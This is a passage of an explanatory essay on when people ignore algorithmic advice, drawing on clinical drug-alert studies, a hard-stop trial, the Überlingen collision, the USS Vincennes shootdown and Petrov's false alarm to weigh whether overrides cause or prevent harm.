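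Requiring a response seems to achieve much less. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested alerts against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with common anti-inflammatory painkillers, because the combination can cause bleeding. Some prescribers got a customised alert that they had to answer, and others got a commercial alert that needed no answer. The customised alert did no better, and prescribers in both groups dropped the drug that triggered the alert only about a quarter of the time.

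Asking for a reason does not guarantee compliance either. Alanazi and colleagues found a high override rate in Medina, where doctors were asked to give reasons. If picking a reason takes one click, it adds a little work without making the doctor reconsider. A supervisor's approval is harder to get, but requiring it can also discourage justified overrides, as it may have done at the Allegheny County hotline.

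Reviews of alert studies report better results than these. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, of which 84% found that alerts improved prescribing. Of the 56 studies without randomisation, 50 found an improvement, but only 8 of the 13 randomised trials did, so weaker methods may have exaggerated the benefits. Five of the ten studies of drug-interaction alerts found an improvement. In one of them, a trial by Bakker and colleagues, the alerts reduced high-risk drug combinations and patients spent less time in intensive care. Another tested an alert that was almost impossible to override.

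### Blocking the order

Strom's team ran that trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, starting in August 2006. The alert concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. The combination was about as good a candidate for blocking as any, since Strom called it "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine. Pharmacists already phoned anyone who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept doing it.

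The alert that Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* blocked clinicians from ordering one of the drugs for a patient on the other. The clinician saw a message that the combination was completely prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To get round the block, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

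The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to the block or to the usual phone call from a pharmacist. They counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Near hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown, or that would have been shown | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 57% | 13.5% |
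| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Patients whose treatment the block delayed or prevented | 4 | – |

The block quadrupled the success rate, a far larger effect than the same team got by requiring a response. The ten-minute limit may have made pharmacists look less effective than they were, because a cancellation after a later call would not have counted. The block became steadily less effective after its first three months, but at the end it was still more effective than the phone calls.

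But four patients missed treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The hospitals' ethics board still judged the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it was so sure the block would work that it did not want the control group to go without one.

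Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the block did more good than harm, because nobody had checked how many patients who received both drugs later bled. Four out of 52 patients is a high rate of disrupted treatment, but a serious bleed can be worse than a short delay.

Whether a block is better than an ordinary alert depends on how many of the orders are necessary and how harmful a delay is compared with a dangerous combination. Suppose doctors place 100 orders for a risky combination, of which 80 are mistakes and 20 are necessary. With an ordinary alert, they drop 40 of the mistaken orders and keep all the necessary ones. A block stops all 80 mistakes but delays the 20 necessary treatments. It prevents 40 more dangerous combinations than the alert but causes 20 delays, so it is worthwhile only if a delay is less than twice as bad as a dangerous combination. If half of the orders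 were necessary, and doctors still dropped half of the mistaken ones with an ordinary alert, the block would prevent 25 more mistakes than the alert and cause 50 delays.

The hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, according to Penn Medicine, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

### Aircraft that fly the manoeuvre themselves

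Aircraft manufacturers have gone further and let the machine carry out its own advice. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through signals from their transponders and estimates how soon one could collide with the airliner. It first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the danger remains, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

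Pilots have only seconds to respond to a collision-avoidance advisory. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared advisories with radar tracks around Boston and found that most pilots responded more slowly or more gently than the system's designers had assumed, and some moved in the opposite direction. A pilot who can see the other aircraft may have a reason to do this, but she doesn't know what its crew has been told to do. Since the Überlingen collision of 2002, international rules have been explicit that pilots should follow an advisory even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

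Airbus developed an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre automatically, and European regulators approved it for the A380 in 2009. Pilots previously had to act to follow an advisory, but in this mode the aircraft follows it unless they disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.

The argument for automation is unusually strong here because everyone involved wants to avoid a collision, there is little time to think, and the other aircraft depends on this one moving the right way. A doctor usually has more time and may have information about the patient that the software lacks. The drawback of automation is that pilots have to notice a wrong manoeuvre and stop it within seconds, and people are bad at this kind of monitoring when a system nearly always works.

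### Changing the advice to match the overrides

An institution can also get rid of overrides by changing the advice. In about 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced a risk tool nationwide. It scored how likely people were to abscond or endanger the public, and recommended whether to detain or release them during their immigration cases. Officers could override the tool, and many did so to detain people it had recommended releasing. In 2017, ICE changed the tool so that it could no longer recommend release, Reuters reported in 2018.

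Suppose the tool recommends release for 20 out of 100 people. Officers release only five of those 20 and detain everyone else, so they override the tool 15 times. If the agency then removes the release recommendation and officers make the same decisions, only the five releases count as overrides. The tool now appears much more influential, although the change had no effect on whom officers released.

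The overrides may not have caused the change, because the new administration wanted to detain more people in 2017 and could have removed the release recommendation even if officers had always followed it. Either way, the new version gave officers who already preferred detention a recommendation to cite, while anyone who wanted to release someone no longer had one.

### How ignored advice can become binding

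According to the drift thesis, advice comes to determine decisions because people stop questioning it. These cases suggest that frequent overrides can lead to the same result, because managers treat each override as a failure and make overriding harder until the advice is binding in practice. This is an inference from separate cases, since none of these studies followed one institution through the whole process.

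The Philadelphia trial supports this claim best. Clinicians kept prescribing the two drugs together despite the pharmacists' calls, so the researchers tried an alert that blocked the order. Automated collision avoidance also supports it, although pilots can still intervene and their failure to comply is not the only reason to automate. Penda's campaign is weaker support because Penda sought to reduce unresolved warnings but left the final decision to the clinician.

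Some evidence also counts against the inference. The Philadelphia hospitals abandoned the block, and most hospitals have tolerated very high override rates for decades without making their alerts binding. ICE changed the advice to bring it closer to what its officers were already doing, so that case supports only the broader point that an institution can remove disagreement between people and an algorithm without finding out which was right.

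Unlike gradual drift, a hard stop is a deliberate choice, so an institution can test it beforehand and reverse it. But a hard stop also hides the evidence that it is wrong. When doctors can override an alert, a cluster of overrides may reveal a bad rule, whereas a blocked order looks like a success. The Philadelphia researchers found the four disrupted treatments because they checked for such harm every month. Without those checks, they would have seen only that compliance had quadrupled.

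## When ignored advice causes harm, and when ignoring it prevents harm

People who ignore advice reject bad advice along with good, so ignoring it does harm overall only if the good advice would have helped more than the bad advice would have hurt. Yet institutions that make advice harder to ignore usually assume that ignoring it is dangerous.

### Adding up the harm

A simple account puts both effects on one scale:

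net harm = (correct advice rejected × average harm that follows) − (wrong advice rejected × average harm avoided)

Suppose doctors at a hospital override 900 alerts in a month, and the hospital measures harm in extra days that patients spend in bed. Rejecting a correct alert adds two days on average. The average is this low because most risky drug combinations injure only a few of the patients who take them. Obeying a wrong alert adds 0.05 days on average, because some patients get a second-best drug for no reason, and a doctor who rejects the alert prevents that harm. The last row of the table assumes that rejecting a correct alert adds only one day.

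| Correct alerts rejected | Wrong alerts rejected | Harm caused | Harm avoided | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 880 | 40 days | 44 days | −4 days |
| 40 | 860 | 80 days | 43 days | 37 days |
| 40 | 860 (milder dangers) | 40 days | 43 days | −3 days |

The number of overrides is the same in every row, but disregard does harm in only one of them.

A negative total means only that the doctors' overrides do less harm than obeying every alert would, which is a low standard when most alerts are false. In the first row, the overrides do slightly less harm, but patients still lose 40 days that a doctor who read the alerts more carefully could have saved.

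The formula must also count only harm that following the advice would have prevented. Rejecting a correct reminder therefore causes little of that harm when doctors order the tests about as often without reminders, as they did in the Zurich potassium trial.

### An alarm that few people act on

If an alarm detects 99% of hazards but people act on only 10% of its warnings, most hazards still get through. Out of 1,000 hazards, the alarm detects 990, people stop 99, and 901 get through. If people acted on every warning, only ten would get through.

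If people act on 10% of warnings, raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% would help them stop only about one more hazard in every 1,000. If they acted on 20% of warnings, with detection still at 99%, they would stop 99 more.

The alarm still does some good, but the danger is that an institution will rely on its 99% detection rate. Suppose a pharmacist used to catch half of the hazards, and the hospital cuts her job because the new software detects nearly all of them. Patients are then less safe, because staff ignore most of the software's alerts and the number of hazards that get through rises from 500 to 901.

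This calculation assumes that people act on true warnings as rarely as on false ones. The share of hazards stopped depends on how often people act on the true ones. If they can tell the two apart, they may accept 60% of true warnings while accepting only 10% of all warnings, and the alarm then stops 59% of hazards.

### What happened to patients after overrides

The best figures on harm come from Wong and colleagues' audit of 2,448 overrides in intensive care in 2016 and 2017, the one in which reviewers judged 81.6% appropriate. The researchers also looked for adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by medicines. They included potential events, meaning errors that could have injured the patient. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* gives the number of events for every 100 overrides:

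| Type of alert | After appropriate overrides | After inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Allergy | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Dose | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Kidney function | 0 | 30.8 |
| Patient's age | 0 | 11.1 |
| All types | 2.7 | 16.5 |

After adjustment, the odds of an event were about six times as high when the override was inappropriate. Patients with inappropriate overrides also spent about 2.25 more days in intensive care. The totals imply roughly 74 events after 450 inappropriate overrides and 55 after 2,000 appropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides were therefore fewer than a fifth of the total but led to more than half of the events.

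This is good evidence that some overrides are much riskier than others, but weaker evidence that following the alerts would have prevented the events. Very ill patients take more drugs, trigger more alerts and stay longer whatever their doctors do. The comparison is also partly circular because it counts potential events, and giving a patient a drug that reviewers think too risky is almost a potential event by definition. Some rows are also based on very few cases, such as the 11.1 for age-related alerts, which is two events among 18 overrides.

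Dose alerts are an exception, because an adverse event followed 11% of the overrides that reviewers had judged clinically justified.

An earlier study of intensive care found far less harm. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), it covered more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified seven adverse drug events, which were again more common after wrong overrides. The difference probably comes more from the studies' methods than from the wards, because the earlier study reviewed old records, while the later one collected cases during treatment.

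### Whether the alerts protect patients at all

To learn what would happen to patients without the alerts, researchers need to compare care with and without them, because comparing good and bad overrides can't show this. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, searched for such studies from 1990 to the end of 2024 and found only eight, seven of them randomised trials, with 43,413 patients in total.

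Drug interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers responded as intended. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with alerts, but this reduction was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 44% lower to 34% higher). With alerts, 0.14% of patients died, compared with 0.07% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. One study found that patients with alerts went home three hours sooner.

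The alerts in these trials may be worthless, or they may be useful but ignored by doctors. The trials can't show which, because they tested alerts as doctors actually used them. If alerts flagged every dangerous interaction and doctors acted on 10% of the warnings, the alerts could prevent only about 10% of the harm. Holbrook and colleagues' interval is far too wide to distinguish a reduction of that size from no effect.

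*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a wider review, found more encouraging results. Seven of the ten studies that reported patient outcomes showed a benefit. But the review covers prescribing alerts of every kind, and counting favourable studies gives small, weak studies the same weight as large, careful ones.

*Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* (2025) found that an alert about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm did not change the risk of that disturbance. The odds of dying in hospital were 43% higher after hospitals introduced the alert. This does not show that the alert caused the extra deaths, because the risk it targeted had not changed and the study compared patients from different periods. Among patients given the antibiotic azithromycin, only 3% were treated before the alert was introduced.

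Nobody has shown that drug interaction alerts, as hospitals use them, make patients safer. The claim that ignoring them injures patients on a large scale is also unproven, because it assumes that following them would help. But ignoring them can still be dangerous. Some are plainly right, and a patient in San Francisco nearly died after several people dismissed one.

### An overdose in San Francisco

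In July 2013, Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, was in the University of California's children's hospital in San Francisco for a routine colonoscopy, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). He needed one tablet of the antibiotic Septra. At a pharmacist's request, his doctor re-entered the dose as 160, meaning milligrams. The software was still set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so it multiplied 160 by his weight and ordered 38½ tablets.

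The system warned of an overdose, but the doctor confirmed the order and the pharmacist processed it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) reports an explanation from Robert Wachter, a physician at the university who wrote a book about the case. He said the doctor and pharmacist saw the number they expected and missed the wrong unit. Clinicians there often overrode alerts because there were so many, and the system gave much the same warning for a dose 38 times too high as for one slightly above the limit.

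The nurse, Brooke Levitt, then trusted the software when she should have doubted it. She thought the dose looked large, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. When she scanned the first tablet, the barcode system confirmed the dose, and she wondered whether the boy was in a research study. She gave him all of the tablets. He had a severe seizure but recovered.

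The scan could not have settled her doubt, because such a system checks the drug against the order, and the order was wrong. Two people had ignored a correct warning, and a third had accepted a reassurance that added no information.

### Two aircraft over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in Germany. Both had TCAS, the system that coordinates its instructions so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The German investigators' account, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs the last minute second by second:

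| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller again tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew noticed that TCAS and the controller were giving them opposite instructions. "It says climb," the copilot said, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. They had pushed the nose down in the same second that TCAS told them to climb, so following it would have meant reversing a decision, as it does for a doctor who gets an alert after choosing a drug. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

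The crew did not know that the controller was working alone and moving between two workstations to handle a late arrival, or that maintenance work had switched off his visual conflict warning and direct telephone lines. A German control centre had received its own alert about two minutes before the collision, and its staff tried eleven times to phone him. He didn't hear the Boeing's crew report that they were descending.

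Each crew did what its own rules required. The Tupolev's flight manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. In the Boeing's manual, the instruction to follow TCAS was clear.

The formula for net harm leaves out what other people do, which mattered a great deal here. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. If the Boeing's crew had also ignored TCAS and stayed at 36,000 feet, the aircraft would have been about 1,100 feet apart at that moment. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved away from each other. They collided because one crew obeyed and the other did not, which is why a pilot's freedom to override is much more dangerous than a doctor's.

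### What the radar showed on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use it as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) does not support that account. According to the report, nobody had ever presented Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and the crew had to make that judgment. The system's recordings do show an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian code. But military aircraft could also use that code, so it suggested a civilian aircraft but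 did not prove it.

The equipment had also given the crew a misleading clue. Soon after the aircraft took off, an operator picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from another aircraft on the ground, because the device kept receiving signals from the airport until someone changed its range setting by hand. The crew labelled the contact an F-14 and interpreted what followed on that assumption. They were already fighting Iranian gunboats, intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and the contact did not answer their radio calls.

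In the last minute, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The aircraft was actually climbing, and was at about 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him. The ship's large shared screens could not show altitude in real time. The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision.

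The inquiry could not reconcile the reports with the recordings. Medical specialists it consulted suggested that stress had led the crew to see what they expected. Three decades later, Cox (2018), the Navy's director of history, offered a different explanation in *The Fog of War*. Cox writes that by the time the captain asked about the contact by its track number, the computer had reassigned that number to an American jet descending far away over the Gulf of Oman. The answer the captain received was correct for that jet, not for the contact he had asked about.

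If Cox is right, the way the system numbered its contacts helped mislead the crew, and being misled by a system is almost the opposite of rejecting its output. His explanation may not cover every report of a descent, and the adviser still had the correct altitude in front of him. The case is best described as a failure to check accurate data, made worse by a confusing display.

Trust in Aegis also played a part. The commander of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had concluded from his own radar that the contact was an airliner. He assumed, according to Cox, that the Vincennes had better information than he did, and kept his conclusion to himself.

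### The missile warning that Petrov rejected

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

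Petrov had reasons to doubt the warning. He thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radar showed nothing, and the satellite system was new. But he later said he had not been certain.

The rarity of surprise attacks also supported Petrov's judgment. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Even if it never missed a real attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Acting on a false missile warning could have started a war, so the officers above Petrov needed far stronger evidence before they acted.

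People often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but nobody knows whether he did. His job was to report what the system showed. His superiors would have decided how to respond, and they might also have doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles.

### Why famous cases can't settle the rate

Three of these cases ended in harm and one did not, but that ratio doesn't show how often ignoring advice is a mistake. Clinicians at the ten sites Wright and colleagues studied overrode about 2.8 million interaction alerts in 2016. One overdose at another hospital shows that dismissing a warning can nearly kill a patient, but it is almost no evidence of whether those millions of overrides were mistakes.

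Cases become famous because of how they end. Investigators spend months on a case in which someone rejected correct advice and people died, but when someone rejects wrong advice, usually nothing happens and nobody records it. Even Petrov's decision stayed secret until the 1990s. Suppose people reject correct advice 1,000 times and wrong advice 10,000 times, and that 1 in 100 of the mistaken rejections becomes known but only 1 in 10,000 of the justified ones. The known cases would be ten disasters and one lucky escape, even though people were right to reject the advice ten times out of eleven.

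The reported facts of a case can also change after it has become an example. The Pentagon first said that the airliner shot down by the Vincennes was diving and outside its normal air route. The inquiry found that it was climbing and inside the route, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported.

A writer could also use these three disasters to argue that people defer too much. The nurse believed the barcode scanner, the Tupolev's crew believed a controller who had lost track of the traffic, and the commander of the Sides believed that a more advanced ship must have better information.

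### Three questions for any system

Each system has to be assessed separately to decide whether ignoring its advice is a safety problem, starting with whether the advice is better than the person's judgment when the two disagree. Overall accuracy can be misleading here. The imaginary hospital's software classified 90% of 10,000 prescriptions correctly, but 98% of its alerts were false. The doctor had already judged each drug safe, so she and the software disagreed only when an alert appeared, and she was right in 98% of those cases. For bail, the algorithm did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but the trial in Dane County showed no clear advantage.

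It also matters whether anyone records what happens after overrides, because otherwise a hospital learns which ones were dangerous only when one causes serious harm. A list of the reasons doctors clicked doesn't show what happened to the patients. Hospitals can keep such records more easily than courts, because the patient usually gets the drug after an override and staff can see its effects. In a study summarised by AHRQ PSNet, investigators reviewed every antibiotic prescription with an overridden alert. They found overdoses that had reached patients and caused symptoms, and they used the findings to refine the system and remove some useless alerts.

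The harm from ignored advice also depends on whether the institution relies on people following it to keep others safe. If a hospital keeps its pharmacists and treats drug alerts as an occasional reminder, ignoring an alert loses only the extra protection it would have added. If the hospital has dropped other checks because it has the software, a dangerous prescription can get through whenever staff ignore a correct alert. It then needs to measure how often staff act on correct alerts and use that figure in its safety calculations, instead of the software's detection rate.

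TCAS failed this last test in 2002 because its protection depended on pilots obeying it, and the rules did not ensure that they would. According to the FAA, its designers assumed that pilots would respond at once and reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds. The Boeing's crew obeyed but took about 12 seconds to reach that rate, and the Tupolev's manual told its crew to give the controller's instructions priority.
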